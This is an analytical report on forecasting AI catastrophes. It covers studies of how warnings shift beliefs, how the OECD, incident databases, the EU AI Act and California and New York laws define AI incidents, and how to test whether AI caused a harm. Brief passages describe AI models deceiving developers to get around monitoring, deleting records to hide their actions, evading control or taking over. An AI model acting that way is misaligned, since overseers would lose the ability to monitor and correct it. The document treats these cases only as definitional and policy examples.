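Psychologists have long argued that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall or imagine it, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Extra detail can make a scenario easier to imagine without making it more probable. For example, a market crash in which AI trading systems all react to one fake headline cannot be likelier than a market crash from any cause. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean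 the greatest risk lies there.

Field tested a vivid scenario on AI experts. Of the 111 who took the survey, 87 continued past a randomly assigned short text. One text was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. Two others were a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

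The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." They became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid text had about the same effect as the baseline. One participant dismissed their text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is only weak evidence against the power of vivid stories. With about 22 people per text, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if that difference was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. Experts have also often heard the arguments before. And the survey asked how much people agreed with statements, so someone could have raised their probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 10% without changing any answer.

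A larger experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), changed the style of a text but kept its substance. The researchers gave 718 Americans articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, and half of the versions described the software in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including views on losing control of AI and on its effect on society. The evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is a reason to doubt that style alone changes people's views much, although human-like language isn't the same as a vivid disaster story.

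Frightening messages may put people off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives, whereas they can picture losing a job. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, and they studied willingness to act, which can be low even among people who think a disaster is likely.

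### Hearing a warning is different from hearing a vague one

In several studies, warnings changed what people thought about AI. None of the studies compared a vague warning with a precise one, so they don't show whether vagueness caused the change.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet, made up of excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's research on AI models that act against their operators. After reading it, people rated AI's effect on society at 1.85 on a five-point scale, down from 2.25. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The researchers tested only the change within this group. Among the people who read the neutral articles, ratings rose slightly on both measures, so the gap between the two groups was about half a point on each.

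The result for loss of control was inconclusive because participants rated different statements before and after reading. They first rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and later rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as we would expect with stronger statements, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers. The Doomsday packet may therefore have increased its readers' concern even though their agreement fell. The survey didn't ask anyone how probable a disaster was.

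In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk and then answered objections and questions. Before and after, attendees chose one of seven probability ranges for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded. The researchers matched both answers for 89 people.

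The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of neighboring ranges, so a few people moving up one range can raise the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident in their answers.

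The study had no control group, the audience chose to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The question also had no deadline, but the event's warning was clear about the outcome, since the book's title says that everyone dies. The increase is therefore better evidence that a clear argument can persuade newcomers than that vague predictions alarm people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale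 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that doomsday stories distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say. In the second study, the headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. In the third, the ratings rose by 0.11, which was well within chance. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

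The capability question was itself vague. The researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which is hard to answer for someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't. They noticed that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each in the later studies.

We also don't know whether any of these changes made people's views less accurate. For avalanches, we can compare people's estimates with rough measurements, but nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was 5% on nearly the same question that the Harvard audience answered. The two groups disagree, but we can't tell whether the audience is too alarmed or the researchers are too complacent.

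### Experiments that vary the vagueness

The closest test of vagueness itself comes from national security. Friedman and colleagues gave 208 officials and 1,458 people recruited online three fictional decisions, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. They randomly assigned people to see the probabilities in words or in numbers. For instance, some people read that intelligence analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location, while others read that the analysts thought it 65% likely.

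In the online group, people who saw numbers supported action less than those who saw words, by an average of 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Among the 208 officials, the difference was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. But in a separate sample of 199 officials, who considered only the hostage rescue, support averaged 5.33 among those who saw words and 4.52 among those who saw numbers. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information.

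We can explain this in two ways, which have opposite implications for AI. People may take "likely" to mean more than 65%, so calling an AI disaster "likely" would make it sound too probable and cause alarm. Or people may think harder about uncertainty when they see a number, so vague warnings would make them careless. We can't tell from the hostage scenario which explanation is right, because under either one people would support the rescue more when the probability is in words.

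Vagueness doesn't always make a difference. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) compared more and less vague ways of expressing uncertainty in speech, text and charts, and found little effect on people's decisions. Hedging had some effect on trust, but not a consistent one. The study used only realistic examples, and more extreme ones might have had a larger effect.

An experiment on AI would need to give people the same prediction in vague and precise versions:

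| Part of the prediction | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | a catastrophe caused by AI | a single failure of an AI system that kills at least 100 people |
| Deadline | sooner or later | before January 1, 2032 |
| Probability | very plausible | a 20% chance |

These make eight combinations. All participants, including a control group that reads no prediction, would then estimate the chance of the precise event happening by the precise deadline. If the forecaster who wrote the prediction meant 20%, an average estimate above 20% among people who read a vague version would suggest alarm, and an average below 20% would suggest complacency. A wider spread of answers would show more disagreement. With about 250 people reading each version of one part, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in averages of a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers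 should also ask participants what event they imagined, perhaps using scenarios like those of Li and colleagues, who described the failure to some participants and let others imagine it.

People who have just read "20%" may repeat it, which would make precise predictions look better than they are. The researchers could reduce this problem by also asking about a decision, such as whether to delay a useful AI product for a year of safety tests. To study vividness, they could add a dramatic story to some versions without changing the event, deadline or probability. To find out whether people correct their beliefs, they could tell everyone that several years had passed without a disaster, then ask for a new estimate.

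## What databases and laws call an AI incident

Forecasters who want something more precise than "AI catastrophe" could borrow an existing definition. An international organization, several databases, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have defined AI incidents or serious AI incidents, mostly so that people know what to report or record. The definitions differ most over events in which nobody gets hurt.

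Suppose a hospital's AI system for calculating drug doses sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. That fault is a hazard even if no patient has received a wrong dose. If the system prescribes a thousand times the right dose, the patient may die, but if a nurse notices the error just before the injection, the event is a near miss.

Everyone would call the death an incident, but people would disagree about the near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for any event that caused harm or could have, including near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the word only for events that caused harm and treats a near miss as a kind of hazard. A forecast of 1,000 AI incidents next year could therefore be right by one definition and wrong by the other, even if nobody disputes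 what happened.

### The OECD's five levels

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 standards and laws. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI systems cause harm, directly or indirectly, through their development, use or malfunction. Four kinds of harm count:

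- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes banks and elections
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial losses

An AI hazard is the same thing with "could plausibly lead to" in place of "leads to". Both terms also have more serious versions, which makes five levels:

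| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | AI could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | AI leads to any of the four kinds of harm |
| Serious incident | AI leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
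| Disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" |

Hazards are graded by the harm they could cause and incidents by the harm they did cause, so the five levels don't run from least to most worrying. A flaw that could let an AI controller black out a whole country is only a serious hazard until the blackout happens, but a chatbot has already caused an incident if it wrongly tells one customer that a product is in stock and the customer wastes a bus fare.

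The definition of an incident is very broad and covers misuse as well as malfunction. Training a model on proprietary information could count before anyone has used the model, because it might infringe copyright. By this definition, AI incidents probably happen every day, so the word "incident" alone is of little use in a forecast about disasters.

The OECD's definition of "disaster" is the closest of the five to a major AI incident, but it sets no numerical threshold. It adapts definitions that the United Nations and the Red Cross use for floods and earthquakes, which depend on whether the people affected can cope with their own resources. An AI-run cyberattack that closed a small town's only hospital might therefore qualify even if nobody died, while an AI error that crashed an airliner and killed 200 people might not, because a large country can cope with a plane crash. The phrase "may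 test" also makes the definition broad, since almost any emergency tests a community's capacity to some extent.

The term "serious" is deliberately loose. Perset and Aranda note that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. This flexibility made the definitions easier for many governments to accept, but resolvers in different countries could reach different answers about the same event.

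The OECD has since used these terms in a reporting form. For *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. For severity, the submitter chooses one of the five levels or writes in another answer.

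The OECD makes the date, the country, and the number of deaths, injuries and dollars lost optional. That makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a witness may not know the death toll. But a report with "disaster" selected could be complete by the OECD's standards and still omit the date and the death toll, both of which a resolver would need.

### How an event gets into a database

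The AI Incident Database currently defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

"Alleged" means the editors don't have to establish that the harm happened. "Near harm" covers near misses, which the OECD would call hazards. "Implicated" means the editors don't have to decide whether the AI was to blame. If a family sues a chatbot company over a relative's death, the editors can list the case long before a court rules, and the case would still fit the definition if the company won.

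The OECD's database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses the OECD's definitions. As Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, it identified incidents and hazards in real time from reputable news outlets, chosen partly by their web traffic. Its severity field mostly covered physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. If an algorithm wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits, that would be an incident under the OECD's definition but would have no obvious place in the severity field.

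AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository, uses "incident" for sudden crises, emergencies, losses and disruptions that the public has learned about and that did harm or could have done. An accident that a company keeps secret therefore isn't an incident until it becomes public, and harm that builds up slowly fits the definition poorly.

In practice, all three databases rely heavily on what journalists and members of the public notice. This matters most for near misses, since a car that almost hits someone rarely makes the news. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries systematically record near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. A database may therefore list few near misses because few happened or because few people heard about them.

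### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

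The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is close to the OECD's, because the OECD aligned its wording with a draft of the Act. But the EU's list leaves out harm to communities, and its item on rights lacks the word "serious". The Act also never defines "incident" on its own.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to fill these gaps. It gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Such ordinary events can count if they lead to serious harm, and some of the thresholds for harm are low. Serious harm to health can include any condition that puts a person in the hospital. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A bicycle crushed by a delivery robot might meet that test, although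 providers should also consider the scale of the harm and its monetary value.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption has to be irreversible. The draft's examples include contaminated water and a substation that takes years to replace. If an AI controller blacked out Spain for a day, the disruption alone would probably not be a serious incident, but the blackout would become one if a patient died because a ventilator lost power.

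The Commission interprets the law as covering only "serious" infringements of rights, although the wording on rights doesn't include that word. An infringement would count only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. Without this limit, authorities could receive many reports that require no action.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning one used for purposes such as hiring, policing or access to essential services, to report a serious incident to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of it:

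| Type of serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests across several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Anything else | 15 days |

Article 55 sets a separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

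As of December 2026, it is unclear who has to report under Article 73. The duty to report has formally applied since August 2, 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider could reasonably argue that until then it has no high-risk system to report on. The Act will also mostly exempt systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design changes significantly.

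The duty on general-purpose models is clearer. According to the law firm Cooley, it has been in force since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required reporting of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not require it for future incidents.

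The Commission's guidance may also change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in late July 2026 that the final version had not appeared, ten months after the draft. A forecaster who relies on the draft's interpretation of "irreversible" or "large scale" risks finding a different one in the final version.

### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

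California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which are the models that take the most computing power to train. Sidhu and colleagues reproduce its definition of a "critical safety incident", which an event can meet in four ways:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
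3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth requires no harm. If a model deleted records of its own actions to hide them from the company's monitoring system, the OECD would call that a hazard, while in California it could be a critical safety incident.

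SB 53 has its own definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
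- evade the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some large accidents. If a frontier model ran a power grid, made an ordinary mistake and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough to qualify, but the model would not have done anything on the list.

The second route also leaves unclear whether the actual casualties must exceed 50. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attack kills 12. We could say that the catastrophic risk materialized, because the model helped with the weapon and people died, or that it didn't, because the risk was of more than 50 casualties. A regulator would surely want the report either way, but a resolver would have to choose one reading to score the forecast.

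Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to a critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final version replaced this with California's term and definition. New York's law therefore still has a numerical threshold, now more than 50 people, in its definition of catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough to count as an incident if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control.

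California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so only the California duty applies in December 2026.

### Four events under each definition

The differences are easier to see with examples. Imagine that these four events all happen in the same month:

- **Suicide.** A man kills himself after weeks of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, and his family alleges that it encouraged him.
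- **Stolen weights.** Hackers copy the weights of a frontier model. Nobody knows who has them, and no harm has come of it so far.
- **Benefits.** Journalists reveal that a government's AI system has spent three years wrongly flagging thousands of immigrants for benefit fraud.
- **Near-collision.** A robotaxi runs a red light and misses a cyclist by a few inches.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | EU AI Act | California and New York |
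|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Yes | Yes | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not |
| Stolen weights | Hazard, probably serious | Unclear | Yes, once public | No | No |
| Benefits | Incident, probably serious | Yes | Doubtful | Serious incident | No |
| Near-collision | Serious hazard | Yes | Possibly, if public | No | No |

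The suicide is the only event with a death, which the OECD and the EU both treat as serious. But Article 73 probably wouldn't require a report, because general-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems under the Act. The developer might still have to report it under Article 55 if the underlying model is powerful enough. In California and New York, one death counts only if it comes from stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot breaking its developer's rules about suicide is a loss of control, but that would stretch the meaning of the term.

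The theft might be the most dangerous of the four in the long run, but it isn't a critical safety incident until somebody gets hurt. It isn't a serious incident in the EU either, although companies should report stolen weights under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Incident Database might or might not include it, since the theft harms the model's owner but the model didn't cause the harm.

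The benefits system harms the most people. In the EU, it is a serious incident if the infringement is large enough, but a system built for public authorities and already in use may not have to comply with the Act until August 2030. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event, and only the news story was sudden. The two state laws don't cover the system because it caused no deaths or injuries and probably doesn't run on a frontier model.

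A near miss like the robotaxi's counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database and as a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the EU's definition excludes it. A fatal robotaxi crash would meet the EU's definition, but Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't require a report, because motor vehicles have their own safety laws and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them.

### Why these definitions may not suit a forecast

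Regulators and database editors can include doubtful cases. Someone can correct a database entry later. Under the European Commission's draft, providers should file an initial report even when they don't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible, because a false alarm causes the authorities little trouble and a late warning could do a lot of harm. A forecast, however, has to resolve one way or the other, so doubtful cases hurt forecasters' scores.

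A broad definition also makes some forecasts too easy. Suppose AI causes an average of five serious incidents a year, as the EU defines them, and that these occur independently. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. Almost everyone would forecast Yes, so the result wouldn't help identify who understands the risk of a disaster.

Forecasters could instead ask how many incidents there will be, but the count depends on reporting as well as on harm. If 100 serious incidents happen every year and the share that companies report rises from 20% to 60%, the official count triples even though incidents are no more frequent. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems can aim to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies responsible for them, and that few manage both, because companies are less willing to volunteer information that could get them fined.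 A new penalty could therefore make the count fall. One study estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife are reported in US aviation, where many systems collect such reports, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

Laws also limit who must report and which products they must report on, for reasons that have little to do with how bad an event is. EU lawmakers left robotaxis out of Article 73 because other laws cover them, and California lawmakers limited SB 53 to frontier models because those were the models they worried about. If a robotaxi fleet failed and killed 60 people, the deaths would meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, but a question about whether Article 73 required anyone to report them would resolve No. A question about critical safety incidents in California would probably resolve No too, because the cars probably wouldn't run on a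 frontier model.

Lawmakers can also change a definition while a question is open. Suppose someone had asked in mid-2025 whether a safety incident under the RAISE Act would happen before 2028. Forecasters would have had in mind 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the final law, one injury from stolen model weights could be enough, and so could a model deceiving its developer without hurting anyone. A question that uses a legal definition should quote the text as of a specific date so that later amendments don't affect the answer.

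Some parts of these definitions are still worth borrowing. The OECD's four kinds of harm are a good checklist for deciding what to count, and its separation of hazards from incidents lets forecasters ask about near misses in a separate question. The threshold that New York dropped would suit a forecast better than the definition that replaced it, because a resolver can count 100 deaths and serious injuries more easily than judge whether a catastrophic risk has materialized. The resolver would still have to decide whether AI caused those deaths and injuries.

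## How far AI must be the cause

Many forecasting questions ask whether AI will "cause" a disaster without defining the word. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a draft question awaiting review, had only a link to a CNN article as its description. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed millions, forecasters would disagree about whether AI or the terrorists caused the deaths.

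Databases, laws and more careful question writers use at least five causal tests. The loosest requires only that someone has linked AI to the harm, and the strictest requires that AI malfunctioned through no fault of any human. Each test includes some events that hardly anyone would blame on AI and excludes some that many people would.

### Five tests, from loosest to strictest

The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in the alleged harm. If a drunk driver dies after hitting a parked robotaxi, the crash could qualify because early news stories may implicate the robotaxi, even though its software did nothing. But the rule misses harm that nobody connects with AI. If an insurer secretly uses an AI system to reject claims, and patients die without treatment, nobody will implicate the system until somebody learns that it exists.

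Under the OECD and EU definitions, an incident must involve harm that AI led to "directly or indirectly". Read literally, this includes the death of a hiker struck by lightning on a trail that a chatbot recommended. It's harder to find an event that such a broad rule wrongly excludes, but one example would be a flood in which 50 people drown because they assume that a mayor's genuine video telling them to flee is a deepfake. AI made them suspicious of videos, but a resolver could not name a particular AI system that led to their deaths.

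Under the but-for test, AI caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The lightning strike passes this test too, because without the chatbot the hiker would have been somewhere else. The test wrongly leaves out harm that AI helped cause but that would have happened anyway. If a criminal gang uses AI to write malware in a day, when its own programmers would have needed a month, AI did not cause the attack under this test, because the gang would have attacked either way.

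Usually nobody knows what the gang would have achieved without AI. Suppose its attack had a 30% chance of success without AI and a 90% chance with it, and that AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. Out of 100 such attacks using AI, 90 would be expected to succeed, and 60 of those would have failed without it. The chance that a given successful attack needed AI is therefore two-thirds. A resolver who requires only that AI was more likely than not necessary would answer Yes, while one who requires near certainty would answer No.

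A stricter rule requires AI to be the primary cause, meaning more to blame than anyone or anything else. This excludes disasters in which AI made the fatal mistake but a human was supposed to catch it. Depending on the wording, it can also include accidents unrelated to the AI's mistakes. A forecasting question about collapsing bridges has both problems, as explained below.

Metaculus' questions about AI malfunctions use the strictest test, which requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly when nobody has ordered it to do harm or negligently failed to monitor it. This test could count a crash in which a power surge destroyed a robotaxi's computer, although the same surge could have disabled an ordinary car. It excludes every deliberate attack, and probably many accidents, since investigators often find that somebody skipped a check. Wooldridge's example of a lethal software update might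 not count either, because he blames companies for rushing their products to market, which sounds like negligence.

### Two bridges

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote roughly 30 questions with checkable answers as an alternative to vague claims about AI. One asks how many thousand deaths or billion dollars in damage an AI system will cause within three days. A user copied it to the prediction market Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*.

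In this question, an AI system causes harm if it is the primary cause, which Carlini explains in terms of who is "legally (or morally) at fault". Deaths in a crash count if a self-driving car was at fault. If a bridge designed by an AI system collapses, the deaths count when no human reviewed the design, but not when an engineer who knew that the system could make mistakes reviewed it and signed off.

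Suppose an AI system designs two identical bridges with the same hidden flaw. An engineer reviews only the second design and misses the flaw. Both bridges collapse, killing 150 people each. Under Carlini's rule, AI caused the deaths at the first bridge and the engineer caused those at the second.

This rule makes sense for Carlini because he wants to know how much damage AI systems could do if people trust them with important decisions. When an engineer signs off on a design, the engineer is still making the decision. But the rule is less useful to someone who wants to know whether AI makes bridges more dangerous. Suppose AI designs 1,000 bridges, and each has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. Engineers review 950 of the designs and catch 80% of the flaws in them. On average, 1.9 of the reviewed bridges and 0.5 of the others will collapse, so the question would leave out about four-fifths of the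 collapses that result from AI's mistakes.

The rule also depends on what counts as a review. An engineer who approves 50 designs a day is barely reviewing them, but a resolver might see only the signature. Carlini's example blames the human for "any failures" in a reviewed design, but a court might decide that the engineer took reasonable care if no competent engineer could have found the flaw. Courts don't hold AI systems legally at fault, so the resolver has to imagine whom we would blame if the AI were a person.

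Under a literal reading, the collapse of a bridge with an unreviewed design counts even if a ship caused it. Carlini presumably meant collapses that result from the design, and could have made that clear with a few more words.

*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gives the collapse of an AI-designed building as an example of a qualifying event and doesn't mention human review. Someone who expects engineers to review nearly all such designs should therefore give that question a higher probability than Carlini's, even if the two had the same threshold and deadline.

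### Substantial involvement within a year

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a but-for test for its 2022 tournament on existential risks. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used the test again in interviews with 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

FRI treats a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, and attributes it to AI only if AI is the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. That includes extinctions that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before the event.

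The phrase "extremely unlikely" means the resolver doesn't have to prove that extinction was impossible without AI. "Substantial" excludes trivial uses, such as transcribing generals' meetings before they start a nuclear war. The time limit excludes remote causes. If AI helps to design a missile in 2040 and a country fires it in a war in 2060, the design work alone would not make AI responsible for the war.

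The time limit can also exclude events that most people would blame on AI. Suppose an AI system designs a virus that spreads for three years without symptoms and then kills nearly everyone. The AI's work falls within the time limit if the event began when someone released the virus, but it came too early if the event began when the population dropped below 5,000. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an accumulative route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms build up over time. A society that AI had weakened for decades might collapse because of a drought, and the resolver would have to decide whether AI's part in the final year was substantial.

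Metaculus uses the tournament's wording in the fine print of its question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. As of early 2025, 44 forecasters had answered it, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. A few must have given very high probabilities to raise the mean so far above the median. Careful wording evidently doesn't make forecasters agree when their views of the future differ so much.

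McCaslin and colleagues used other causal rules for some of the 75 questions that came out of their interviews:

- **Corporate harm.** A panel of experts concludes that the damage would not have happened without the AI systems that a company used.
- **A nuclear accident.** A current or former official says that an AI system caused it.
- **Accidental damage.** The groups that designed or deployed the AI systems did not intend the harm.
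- **More than a million deaths.** A panel decides that the deaths were not the intention of any human with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions.

The official's statement is the easiest to check, but a government could blame AI to protect a general or deny its role to protect a contractor. The last two rules depend on what people intended, so they exclude a successful terrorist attack even if AI carried out the whole attack.

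### Why FRI left out part of Ord's definition

The but-for test is harder to apply when the harm is abstract. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, as well as a collapse of civilization or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later project that brought together people concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger, FRI limited the definition to extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

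Josh Rosenberg of FRI, writing as Jhrosenberg on an online forum, said the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. But after several expert interviews, they could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and the destruction of long-term potential was even harder to set criteria for. Their advisers who were concerned about AI thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

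A but-for question is harder to resolve for a loss of potential than for extinction. For extinction, the resolver has to judge whether people would still be alive without AI. To judge a loss of potential, the resolver would have to compare everything humanity could still achieve with everything it could have achieved without AI. Philosophers don't agree on how to make that comparison. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, and what kind of probabilities an expected value should use. A resolver would need to settle such questions before judging AI's role.

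Under FRI's definition of collapse, the world's yearly output must stay below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. The numbers are exact, so forecasters know what they are estimating, but the definition is no easier to resolve because nobody can check the result in time to score them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He thinks AI systems could take control of the world while the economy grew rapidly and plenty of people survived. Rosenberg agreed that FRI needed better criteria for a takeover, but noted that the two groups had also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

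### Four hard cases

Smaller disasters can be just as hard to classify. Consider these four:

- **Cyberattack.** A man with little technical skill tells an AI agent to attack a hospital network. The agent finds a weakness and writes the code, and patients die.
- **Suicide.** A man kills himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot.
- **Military strike.** An AI system selects a building as a target, and an officer approves it within a minute. The building is a school.
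- **Share prices.** A company releases a cheap and capable model, and its competitors' shares lose $1 trillion in value. Something like this happened to technology companies in January 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular.

| Case | Implicated | Directly or indirectly | But-for | Primary cause | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
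| Suicide | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Unknowable | Depends on what the chatbot wrote | Doubtful |
| Military strike | Yes | Yes | Yes, if officers would not have chosen the school themselves | Probably not | No, if the officer was careless |
| Share prices | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The cyberattack passes the but-for test because the man could not have done it alone, but he is clearly the one at fault. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* would count an attack like this if it did enough damage. Under a clarification from February 2025, a disaster qualifies if a human tells an AI system to cause it but leaves the detailed planning and control to the AI. It doesn't qualify if the AI was only a research assistant. This rule depends on who did the work, regardless of intent. The question was to resolve as N/A for cases in between, which may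 include most real attacks, since criminals and AI systems can share the work in many ways.

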